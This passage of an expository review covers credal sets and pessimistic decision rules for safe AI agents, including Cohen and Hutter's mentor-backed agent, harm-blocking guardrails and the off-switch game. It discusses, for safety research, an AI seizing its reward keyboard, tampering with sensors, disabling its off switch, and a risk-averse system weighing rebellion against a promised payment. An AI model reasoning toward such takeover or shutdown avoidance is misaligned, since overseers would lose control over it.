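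$$\frac{p}{0.1 + 0.9p}.$$

Each green marble multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten. But for every prior in the set there is another whose odds started ten times lower, so the set covers the same range as before. Even if the set excludes priors of exactly 0 and 1, the probability of "all green" can still be anywhere between 0 and 1 after four billion green marbles in a row.

Rinard also argues that the full range from 0 to 1 misdescribes ignorance. Suppose you know that one urn holds only green marbles and know nothing about a second. You should be more confident of drawing green from the first. On the standard reading of credal sets, every distribution in your set must then give green a higher probability for the first urn than for the second. So none of them can give green a probability of 1 for the second urn, which means your set doesn't cover the full range.

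Philosophers call the failure to learn "belief inertia". Seamus Bradley replies that it needn't trouble defenders of imprecise probability, and argues that some imprecise models do better than single distributions when judged on coherence, learning and invariance together. Walley's beta priors do learn, because each is worth only two flips and none is stubborn enough to resist the data for long. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) describes another of Walley's solutions, which mixes a fixed prior $Q_0$ with the set of all priors:

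$$(1-\varepsilon)\,Q_0 + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{Q}_{\text{all}}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If $Q_0$ assigns probability 0.5 to each of the two hypotheses about the marbles and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the probability of "all green" initially ranges from 0.45 to 0.55. After one green marble, it ranges from about 0.89 to 0.92.

The drawback is that someone has to choose $Q_0$ and $\varepsilon$, or restrict the set in some other way that the evidence doesn't dictate. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder raises this problem for people who want the set to contain every distribution compatible with the evidence, and argues that for them inertia extends beyond a few odd cases. An engineer can probably tolerate an arbitrary restriction, because a set that allows learning is more useful than a principled one that prevents it. But nobody should then describe the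 set's bounds as what the evidence alone supports.

*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) analyses a more practical weakness of near-ignorance. Suppose the agent watches Walley's coin through a camera that misreads one flip in a thousand. The set contains priors under which the coin almost certainly never lands heads. Seeing one head directly would rule that out, but a camera reading of heads could be an error. For any number of such readings, the set contains a prior extreme enough that they are all probably errors. The lower bound therefore stays at 0 forever, and by the same argument the upper bound stays at 1. Since every robot has imperfect sensors, its designer can't just start it with a nearly ignorant set and expect the data to narrow it.

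### Disagreement between networks

Most recent work concerns neural networks that classify inputs. Given a photograph, such a network outputs a probability for each possible label. The easiest way to build a credal set from these outputs is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, then record the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives to each label. The set contains every distribution within those bounds. (Researchers use the same method with reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers.) The set may not contain the true distribution, even on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

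Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this kind of disagreement mostly reflects the randomness of training. Their method, CreDRO, trains each network for a different amount of distribution shift. One network trains only on the hardest half of each batch, another on the whole batch, and the rest on fractions in between. The hard examples often come from groups that are rare in the training data and might be more common elsewhere.

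Nobody can observe how uncertain a network ought to be, so researchers usually test these sets with out-of-distribution detection. They mix familiar images with images from another dataset and check whether uncertainty is higher for the unfamiliar ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing scores 50%.

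After training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, 20 CreDRO networks scored 97.4% at spotting pictures of house numbers and 92.5% at spotting photographs from CIFAR-100, which has other categories. An ordinary ensemble that averaged its networks' predictions scored 94.8% and 90.6%. CreDRO's advantage over other credal sets may be fragile. When *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* repeated the comparison in October 2026 with ten networks per method, CreDRO scored 97.2% and 91.8%, while plain intervals from an ordinary ensemble scored 97.1% and 91.8%. In the original experiments, training the most specialised network on the hardest half of the examples rather than the hardest 90% also made little difference, so the imagined shifts may not have contributed much.

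Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make the broader case for such methods in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, arguing that a single distribution can't express ignorance about how the data arose. They report that models with credal sets and similar outputs detect unfamiliar images better than Bayesian networks and ordinary ensembles do. But the models they compare differ in training method as well as in the form of their output.

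Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, treated the same predictions from six kinds of model either as a credal set or as equally likely members of a distribution, with three ways of measuring uncertainty for each. At telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the best measure for sets scored 83.0% and the best for distributions 81.7%. The most popular measure for sets, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, scored only 78.0%. On corrupted photographs of ships, the same three figures were 85.6%, 85.1% and 79.3%. The choice of measure mattered more than the choice between sets and distributions, and neither form did better on every task. This undercuts the claim that sets are inherently better for detecting the unfamiliar. It leaves open whether sets lead to better decisions, since a maxmin agent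 chooses by worst-case payoffs, which these measures don't include.

### Several priors or several training sets

*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that is closer to Walley's approach. The designer lists several priors over a network's internal parameters and several likelihoods, which describe how the data depend on those parameters. The method computes an approximate posterior for each combination of prior and likelihood, so three priors and two likelihoods give six posteriors. Each posterior gives a predicted distribution over labels, and the credal set contains all mixtures of these distributions. The user can then ask for the smallest group of labels whose probability is at least, say, 95% under every distribution in the set.

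That 95% holds for the real world only if the set contains the true distribution, which it may not after a shift. The paper reports better results than an ensemble of Bayesian networks in predicting motion for self-driving cars and in modelling blood glucose for an artificial pancreas. In principle, the set should widen where the data constrain the predictions less, because the choice of prior then matters more. But the set can only reflect differences between the priors the designer chose, and similar priors may well give similar predictions for an input that none of them fits.

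Another approach starts from several training sets, each collected under different conditions. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) estimate a distribution from each and build a credal set around all of them. For the delivery robot, the dry and wet warehouses would give a set that covers every slip rate from 10% to 40%, including the polished floor's.

An icy floor with a slip rate of 60% would fall outside the set. To add a margin, the designer can assume that some fraction $\varepsilon$ of each estimated distribution is wrong in an arbitrary way. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the range grows to between 8% and 52%, and $\varepsilon$ must be at least 1/3 to include the ice. Caprio and colleagues prove limits on how badly a learned model can do under a new distribution, assuming that distribution lies in the set. Their guarantee therefore holds only if the shift is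 within the range of past variation or a little beyond it. The robot gets no warning when a shift is larger, because the set is equally wide wherever it goes.

Conformal prediction can guarantee, rather than assume, that the credal set usually contains the true probabilities. In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) start with a trained classifier and a separate calibration set of examples that several people have labelled. If 30 of 50 people call an image a bird and 20 call it an aeroplane, its label distribution is 60% bird and 40% aeroplane. Each example's score is the classifier's confidence in the labels, averaged over the example's label distribution. With 99 examples and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. For a new image, the credal set contains every label distribution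 whose score is at or above the threshold.

This set contains the true label distribution with a probability of at least 90% if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A distribution shift breaks this condition. The experiments split each dataset at random into calibration and test halves, which ensures exchangeability, so they don't test what happens without it. Even with exchangeability, the 90% is an average over inputs, and coverage could be much worse on rare, strange ones.

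The set can also narrow in unfamiliar situations, when it should widen. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the classifier's confidences in three labels are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The set then allows the first label any probability from about 0.51 to 1. If an unfamiliar image leaves the classifier unsure, with confidences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, no label distribution can reach the threshold, and the set is empty. A different scoring function might avoid this, but a designer who wanted caution would have to check.

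### Measuring familiarity directly

CreWare, the method that *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* introduced in October 2026, comes closest to what the proposal needs. It uses the fact that a trained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and that similar images tend to have similar embeddings. Given a new image $x$, CreWare assigns every training image a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how close its embedding is to that of $x$. The sum of the weights, $e(x)$, is the amount of nearby evidence, and each label's share of it gives a best estimate $\hat{p}$. The credal set is built from all distributions $p$ that satisfy

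$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{p} \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e(x)}.$$

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far $p$ is from $\hat{p}$. The number $\alpha$ sets how well a distribution must explain the nearby evidence, compared with the best estimate, to stay in the set.

If all the nearby images have the same label, the upper probability of any other label is $1 - \alpha^{1/e(x)}$. With $\alpha = 0.95$, this is 0.5% when the evidence $e(x)$ is equivalent to ten close matches, and 99.4% when it is equivalent to a hundredth of a close match. In effect, CreWare uses the number of relevant observations where Walley's formula uses the total number of flips.

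On CIFAR-10 this gave a modest improvement, with scores of 98.0% for house numbers and 93.1% for CIFAR-100. The improvement was much larger for networks trained to classify blood cells and then given other kinds of medical image. The table shows their scores, including those of a method from *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) that needs less computation. It takes one network and shifts its outputs as far as possible while the network still fits the training data almost as well.

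| Unfamiliar images | Ensemble intervals | CreDRO | Credal Bayesian | Decalibration | CreWare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 77.3% | 76.1% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 90.6% |
| Kidney cells | 44.0% | 36.2% | 0.9% | 73.4% | 99.9% |
| Skin lesions | 63.7% | 60.3% | 78.8% | 69.8% | 96.2% |
| Photographs of retinas | 6.7% | 6.2% | 33.7% | 25.8% | 99.5% |
| Cross-sectional scans of retinas | 18.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 44.5% | 99.8% |
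| Breast ultrasound | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 98.3% |

Many of the older methods' scores are far below 50%. Shown a breast ultrasound and a blood cell, the ensemble was more uncertain about the blood cell 97.5% of the time. An agent relying on those sets would have been most confident when it didn't recognize what it was looking at. The credal Bayesian method may deserve a better test, since its inventors hadn't published their priors and the experimenters had to use a software library's defaults. But settings probably don't explain why so many methods failed in the same way.

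CreWare has an advantage here because it measures familiarity, which is what the test is about. The paper acknowledges that critics have questioned the test because being unsure whether an image comes from a new source is different from being unsure about its label. The method also depends on the embeddings. If a polished floor looks dry on the robot's camera, CreWare will give it the narrow set of a dry floor. It is an open question whether CreWare's sets come with any formal guarantee of containing the truth.

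### How wide is wide enough?

A set of probabilities protects an agent only if it contains the true one. One of the October paper's experiments shows how easily a set can leave it out. A simulated car can reach its goal by a short road with three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or by a long, safe detour. It plans from records of earlier visits to each cell. If the records for a hazardous cell show no crashes, its upper crash probability is 0.85 after one visit, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The last figure is below the true value of 0.10, so the set is too optimistic. A hazardous cell has about a 12% chance of going twenty visits without a crash.

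The agent in the experiment never crashed, because it didn't rely on the set alone. It planned for the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, which kept it off the short road even when it judged a crash unlikely. A plain maxmin agent that had seen twenty safe visits to every hazardous cell would have taken the short road. (It would have been right to, on average. The short road earns an expected 20.4 points and the detour 14.)

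Widening all the sets is risky too. The detour passes through 25 ordinary cells, each with 1,000 safe visits on record. Each cell's upper crash probability is tiny, but together they give the detour an upper crash probability of 4.6%. With only 100 visits to each ordinary cell, the same formula gives 38%. The short road, after twenty safe visits to each hazardous cell, would come out at about 30%, so the agent would judge the safe route more dangerous simply because it is longer.

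Taken to the extreme, this becomes the paralysis objection. If the set is wide enough to be sure of containing the truth, then for each available action it will include some hypothesis under which that action is a disaster. In the server example, asking the engineer was safe only because the problem stipulated that it always earned 1 point. If the set also includes a hypothesis under which the request itself sets off the harmful code, asking may look as bad as acting. Doing nothing can be a disaster too, because under some hypothesis the servers urgently need the update. When every action has the same terrible worst case, the maxmin rule ranks them all equally.

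One reply is that the set only needs to be wide where evidence is scarce. The October paper tested this on a simulated hospital that could send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carried a penalty of 20 points, and the training data contained only about six examples of one unusual form of sepsis. A single network that minimised the expected penalty averaged 1.63 points per patient overall and 10.2 in the worst cases. CreWare with the paper's cautious rule averaged 1.97 overall and 6.7 in the worst cases. When the same rule used an ensemble's sets, which were wide in the wrong places, it sent nearly everyone to intensive care, at roughly three times the average penalty. More data fixed this: with 30 examples of the unusual form instead of six, the ensemble did about as well as CreWare.

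Another reply is to choose the width by a statistical standard. For a single unknown probability and plenty of data, keeping every value with a relative likelihood of at least 0.15, as the driving experiment did, gives an interval that contains the truth about 95% of the time. The image experiments used a cutoff of 0.95, which by the same standard would give an interval that contains the truth only about 25% of the time. The theory doesn't apply exactly to weighted evidence from embeddings, but the gap suggests that a set can be very good at flagging strange images and still be too narrow to trust for decisions. Cohen and Hutter set the width by adding models, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability reaches a chosen level.

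Kosoy and Pathak's agent treats many credal sets as rival hypotheses and learns which fits, instead of relying on one all-purpose set. It can start with modest claims about the world and still end up with useful ones, as long as at least one hypothesis is true.

The most practical reply to the paralysis objection is that maxmin needs only one action whose worst case is acceptable, such as stopping the car or calling the engineer. If the designers have good reason to believe that this fallback is safe, they can leave the hypotheses under which it isn't out of the set, and keep the set wide about everything else. Their reasons have to be independent of the agent's own uncertainty, because an agent that assumes asking is safe will ask even if the harmful update has also compromised the channel to the engineer.

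## Caution: agents that plan for the worst plausible model

In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent can fall back on a mentor, who chooses an action whenever the agent asks. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause an unprecedented event on its own initiative. The proof also shows that the agent's caution comes only partly from the maxmin rule.

### How the pessimistic agent chooses

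At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its world-models by posterior weight.
2. It goes down the ranking and keeps models until their combined weight exceeds a chosen share, $\beta$.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across the models it has kept, $\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights, and works out how much reward that mentor would earn in that world.
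5. If this estimate exceeds the worst-case value from step 3 by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Step 3 is the maxmin rule, even though the agent keeps a list of models rather than a convex set, because adding all mixtures of those models wouldn't change any policy's worst case.

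Suppose the agent has four world-models and is choosing between a new plan and its usual one, with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Running total | Value of new plan | Value of usual plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the fourth model predicts a catastrophe. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent stops after the third model, finds a worst case of 0.7 for the new plan, and prefers it to the usual plan. With $\beta = 0.99$, it keeps all four models and sticks with the usual plan. A single-prior agent expects 0.836 from the new plan and adopts it. So $\beta$ determines whether the agent ignores a 2% chance of catastrophe or rejects the new plan because of it.

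Suppose $\beta$ is 0.99 and the agent is sure that its mentor would adopt the new plan. If it draws the first model, it puts the mentor's value at 0.9, which is 0.4 above its own worst case. With a margin equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, it then asks one time in five. Across all four models, it asks about 17% of the time. But if it were sure that the mentor would stick with the usual plan, it wouldn't ask at all, however little it knew about the new one. Unless every plan has a worst case of zero, uncertainty alone doesn't make this agent ask; it asks because the mentor might do better.

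### Three theorems

Besides realizability, Cohen and Hutter assume that the mentor's real policy is among the agent's models of the mentor. Their first result is that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually earns at least about as much as the mentor's would.

To see why, suppose the mentor kept a clear advantage forever. The agent would then keep asking the mentor, with a probability that never fell below some fixed level, and would see what the mentor's actions lead to. Models that predicted these results wrongly would lose weight, until all the top models agreed about how well the mentor does. The agent could then match the mentor by copying, even under the worst of those models. Since the agent picks the policy with the best worst case, the mentor's advantage can't last.

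The agent may also outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5. The agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is.

The second result is that the agent's probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Once the mentor has no real advantage, a random draw will rarely put the mentor's value above the agent's own by a positive margin.

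The third result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$, imagine a twin of the true world that is identical until $E$ happens and pays zero reward forever afterwards. Until $E$ happens, no evidence can tell the two apart, so the twin's weight stays at a fixed fraction of the true world's weight. Misleading evidence can reduce both weights, but the chance that they ever fall to $1/c$ of their starting values is at most $1/c$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent will therefore probably keep the twin on its list for as long as $E$ hasn't happened. Any action that brings $E$ about then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else, or asks the mentor if every action is worth zero. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time without the mentor is at least

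$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the twin's prior weight. The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even think of it. If the mentor would never cause a particular catastrophe either, it probably won't happen at all.

### What the theorems require

The twin may have a very small weight. Suppose the true world has a prior weight of 1% and the twin has a millionth of that, which is roughly what a prior favouring short programs would give it if $E$ took 20 binary digits to describe. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, $1-\beta$ can be no larger than $10^{-10}$. With $\beta = 0.99$, the formula gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control would raise the true world's weight before the agent took over. That helps, but the ratio of the twin's weight to the true world's stays the same. Designers also can't calculate the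 right $\beta$ for an event they haven't thought of.

Such a high $\beta$ also keeps the agent from doing good things for the first time, such as curing a disease. Some unprecedented events are unavoidable, too. Every year, one possible model predicts that all rewards will drop to zero at midnight on New Year's Eve. If the agent still considers this model at midnight, every action has a worst case of zero, and the mentor has to take over. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so the first reward of the new year rules the model out. A designer can probably meet this assumption by rescaling the rewards. Without it, a reward of zero would not rule out the model, and the agent might keep asking the mentor to take over.

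The assumption that the model class contains the truth is more demanding here than it looks, because the class must also contain the twins. The delivery robot with one model for dry floors and one for wet floors has no model in which some new action is fatal, so the theorem gives it no protection. A handful of neural networks trained on the same data probably wouldn't include such a model either. Cohen and Hutter get the twins by including every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory, which makes the agent impractical to run. The first two results also set no time limit, so the agent might take an extremely long time to perform as well as its mentor.

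The theorem protects only against unprecedented events. If the mentor has ever taken an action with a small chance of starting a fire, the agent may take such actions too, and one of them may start a fire.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own rewards. An agent whose operator types in its rewards might have two models, one in which reward is whatever someone types and another in which it is the operator's satisfaction. A single-prior agent could benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that kept both models would judge a takeover by the second, under which it would presumably receive little reward. They offer this argument as motivation, and it depends on the second model having enough weight for the agent to keep considering it.

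### Copying a trusted policy

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same idea to an agent that has no rewards and only tries to copy a demonstrator. The agent keeps a model of the demonstrator if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With the four weights in the table, the fourth model would stay if $\alpha$ were 0.02 or less. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

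For example, one model of a driver might give braking a 70% probability and steering 30%, while another gives each 50%. The agent then brakes with probability 50%, steers with probability 30% and asks with probability 20%. Unlike the pessimistic agent, it may ask whenever its models disagree about what the driver would do.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true demonstrator stays on the list forever with high probability if $\alpha$ is far below its prior weight. They also prove that the agent asks less and less, and that events the demonstrator would be extremely unlikely to cause remain unlikely. In a toy simulation, the agent chose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients, starting with about half a million possible demonstrators. It asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Only three steps in eight involved a client, so it asked on about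 4% of the steps that required a decision. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker. With these settings and equal prior weights, its upper limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is too large to rule out anything in a run of 32,768 steps.

A pessimistic imitator might be useful for training language models. Companies often train a model to predict human text and then improve it with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail when the original model is a Bayesian imitation of trustworthy people. It fails because of another kind of twin, a person who behaves normally until something unprecedented happens and then does whatever earns the most reward. This twin fits all past behaviour, so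 the imitator can't rule it out. If the twin takes 20 more binary digits (bits) to describe than a trustworthy person, it has about a millionth of that person's weight, and the agent can adopt its behaviour for a one-off penalty of about 20 bits. More training data helps only very slowly, because it doesn't lower the twin's relative weight until something unprecedented happens.

The pessimistic imitator avoids this problem. As long as the true demonstrator is on its list, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. It therefore gives zero probability to anything the demonstrator would never do, so the penalty for taking such an action becomes infinite.

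To test for the problem, Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher who earned more reward the more positive a student's replies were. Even with a fairly tight limit on the total penalty, the teacher learned to say nothing in much of the conversation, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original model to the more heavily trained teacher 89% of the time. The experiment supports their diagnosis but doesn't test their remedy, because they know of no practical way to compute a pessimistic imitator. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to recommend substituting an ensemble of models unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

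### Blocking actions that might do harm

A separate system could also apply the pessimism by checking another agent's actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. The average of their estimates could be far too low, but the highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the correct one. Using the same rule for keeping theories as the imitator, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step,

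$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^{\alpha}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i),$$

where $I^{\alpha}$ is the list of kept theories and $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight. A guardrail can then block any action for which the right-hand side exceeds some limit.

Suppose the four models in the table put the probability of harm at 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%. The weighted average is 3.4%, so a guardrail that applies a 10% limit to the average allows the action. A pessimistic guardrail with $\alpha = 0.05$ also allows it, because it drops the fourth model. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it keeps that model and blocks the action.

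The bound doesn't require the data to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it can still hold after a distribution shift. But the true theory has to be on the original list and describe both the old situation and the new one.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if any single reward is too high. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. At values in between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that averaged over the theories. With 1,024 possible theories and equal prior weights, a 95% guarantee would have required $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, which is in the overcautious range.

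This experiment gives little reason to prefer the worst case to the average. But it was an easy test for averaging, because the simulation drew the true theory from the same prior that the guardrail used. The experiment therefore can't show which guardrail would do better with a bad prior.

Pessimism might help more against tampering. One theory could define harm as what actually happens and another as what a sensor records. Their predictions are identical until the sensor first fails, so earlier evidence can't distinguish them. A guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ will therefore keep both. If tampering with the sensor counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block even the first attempt.

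Later work develops guardrails of this kind under the name "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a Scientist AI to block another system's action if the probability of harm is too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses a posterior that covers several interpretations of "harm", and measures the remaining risk by how much the guarded system raises the odds of harm compared with one that always abstains. By that measure, always abstaining adds no risk, even when it allows a disaster that the system could have prevented.

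### When doing nothing is the gamble

The maxmin rule itself doesn't favour abstaining. Suppose a patient's chance of having a disease is somewhere between 5% and 40%. Without treatment, the outcome is worth 100 if the patient is healthy and 0 if sick. Treatment works but has side effects, so it is worth 80 for a healthy patient and 60 for a sick one. A single-prior agent that uses the midpoint, 22.5%, doesn't treat, because the expected value is 77.5 without treatment and 75.5 with it. A maxmin agent treats, because in the worst case, 40%, the expected value is 60 without treatment and 72 with it.

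The choice reverses if the uncertainty is about the treatment. Suppose the patient is definitely sick, and leaving them untreated is worth 50. Treatment is worth 90 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails, and the chance of failure is between 20% and 60%. At the midpoint of 40%, treatment has an expected value of 58, so a single-prior agent treats the patient. At the worst case of 60%, the expected value is 42, so a maxmin agent does not.

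Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013), in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, found this pattern in a general model of doctors who dislike ambiguity. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, extended it to doctors who can order a test first. Both papers used the smooth ambiguity rule, and Sevim and Felder expect maxmin to have the same effect on treatment. When the diagnosis is ambiguous, ambiguity aversion makes testing more attractive compared with doing nothing but less attractive compared with treating at once. So a cautious agent won't necessarily gather more information before it acts.

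In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) considers a rule for public policy that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The maxmin rule does the same if the credal set contains every possible distribution. To eliminate the worst case for every pandemic risk, a government might have to keep people at home "today, tomorrow and the day after". The rule would also ban a technology that might produce $2 billion a year in net benefits but could at worst lose $10 million. Sunstein would first ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what society would lose by guarding against it. People can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

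Similarly, an AI agent that runs a dam and can't rule out a collapse might, under the maxmin rule, order a mass evacuation that a single-prior agent would consider unjustified. If nobody has ever ordered such an evacuation, a high enough $\beta$ will make Cohen and Hutter's agent keep a model in which ordering one is disastrous. If it also keeps a model in which failing to order one is just as bad, both choices have a worst case of zero and the mentor decides. The agent is conservative because it considers models in which any new step is fatal, and because the mentor takes over when nothing looks safe. A maxmin agent without those models or a mentor may take drastic action.

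### Caution about resources

An agent can also be cautious without any set of probabilities. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that companies should train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Such a system would prefer $40 for certain to a 50% chance of $100. A system with bad goals might then accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a takeover.

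Forethought's main example uses the utility function $u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$, where $w$ is wealth in dollars, so utility never exceeds 1. Suppose the system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning almost unlimited resources and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Suppose it also thinks there is a 51% chance that humans would keep a promise to pay it $x$ dollars. Rebelling has an expected utility of about 0.5 and cooperating has $0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x})$, so a promise of about $394 is enough to make the system cooperate, whereas a system that valued every dollar equally would need to be promised more than half the universe's resources.

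Risk aversion works even when the odds are known, where maxmin is weakest. A maxmin agent that valued every dollar equally would still rebel if the lowest probability of success in its set were 20%, because a 20% chance of gaining the universe would be worth more to it than any realistic payment. Risk aversion may also be easier to train, since it is a broad target and developers can reward it accurately. But it doesn't increase when the system meets something unfamiliar, and it fails if the system becomes nearly certain that a rebellion would succeed. A system with too much risk aversion would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than take a 51% chance of being paid $394.

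Combining risk aversion with the maxmin rule could backfire. Suppose a risk-averse system puts its chance of a successful rebellion between 45% and 50%, and the chance that humans will pay it for cooperating between 30% and 95%. If it used the midpoints, a promise of $150 would be enough to make it cooperate. Under the maxmin rule, it uses the lowest probability for each option, 45% for rebellion and 30% for payment, and no payment is large enough. Cooperating is the more ambiguous option here, so developers would have to convince such a system that they would pay before giving it a credal set.

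## Deference and shutdown when beliefs are a set

An agent's doubts about people can also affect whether it defers (hands a decision to a human instead of acting) and whether it lets anyone switch it off. A credal set sometimes makes an agent more willing to defer or be switched off, and sometimes less.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It has a plan worth $U$ to the human, who knows $U$ when the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

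- *Act.* The robot bypasses the human, for instance by disabling its off switch, and carries out the plan. This is worth $U$.
- *Switch itself off.* This is worth 0.
- *Defer.* The robot tells the human about the plan and waits. The human either lets it go ahead, for $U$, or switches it off, for 0.

A perfectly rational human allows the plan if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative. Deferring is therefore worth $U$ or 0, whichever is larger, and for any distribution $p$,

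$$E_p[\max(U,0)] \ \ge\ \max\{E_p[U],\,0\}.$$

So deferring is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The robot can reason that if the human stops it, the plan must have been bad. This reasoning works even when the robot is very confident in its plan. It wouldn't work if the robot thought the human interrupted at random, because an interruption would then carry no information about the plan.

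Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot a single distribution, but their result also holds under maxmin. Under the distribution in the set where deferring does worst, acting does no better than deferring, so the worst case for acting can't be higher than the worst case for deferring. The same is true of switching off.

In an invented example, a robot's plan gains 10 points if it is good and loses 10 if it is bad, and $p$ is the chance that it is good. Acting is worth $10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1)$, and deferring to a rational human is worth $10p$. If $p$ lies between 0.90 and 0.95, acting has a worst case of 8 and deferring has a worst case of 9. If the robot becomes less sure of its plan and lowers the bottom of the range to 0.60, the worst cases fall to 2 and 6, so the advantage of deferring grows from 1 point to 4. If the bottom of the range is 0, deferring and switching off both have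 a worst case of 0, so the robot has no reason to choose one over the other.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an AI agent might not defer because it might not value learning, or because it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. The first isn't a problem in this game, even though maxmin agents sometimes turn down free information, because the human makes the final choice and the robot never has to act on what it learns. The second is more serious, because the human's choice may be a poor guide to what people want.

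### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

Suppose the human errs with probability $e$, either blocking a good plan or allowing a bad one. A good plan then goes ahead with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so deferring is worth

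$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e).$$

Acting is still worth $10(2p-1)$. Deferring is better when $e < 1-p$, that is, when the human is less likely to be wrong than the plan is to be bad. A maxmin robot makes the same comparison with the highest $e$ and the lowest $p$ in its set, if the two can vary independently. The table compares it in two cases with a single-prior robot, which uses a best guess for each probability.

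| | Chance the plan is good | Chance the human errs | Single prior | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure about the human | 0.90 to 0.95, best guess 0.925 | 0 to 0.30, best guess 0.05 | Defers (8.75 against 8.5) | Acts (8 against 6) |
| Unsure about the plan | 0.70 to 0.98, best guess 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.15, best guess 0.08 | Acts (9 against 8.7) | Defers (5.5 against 4) |

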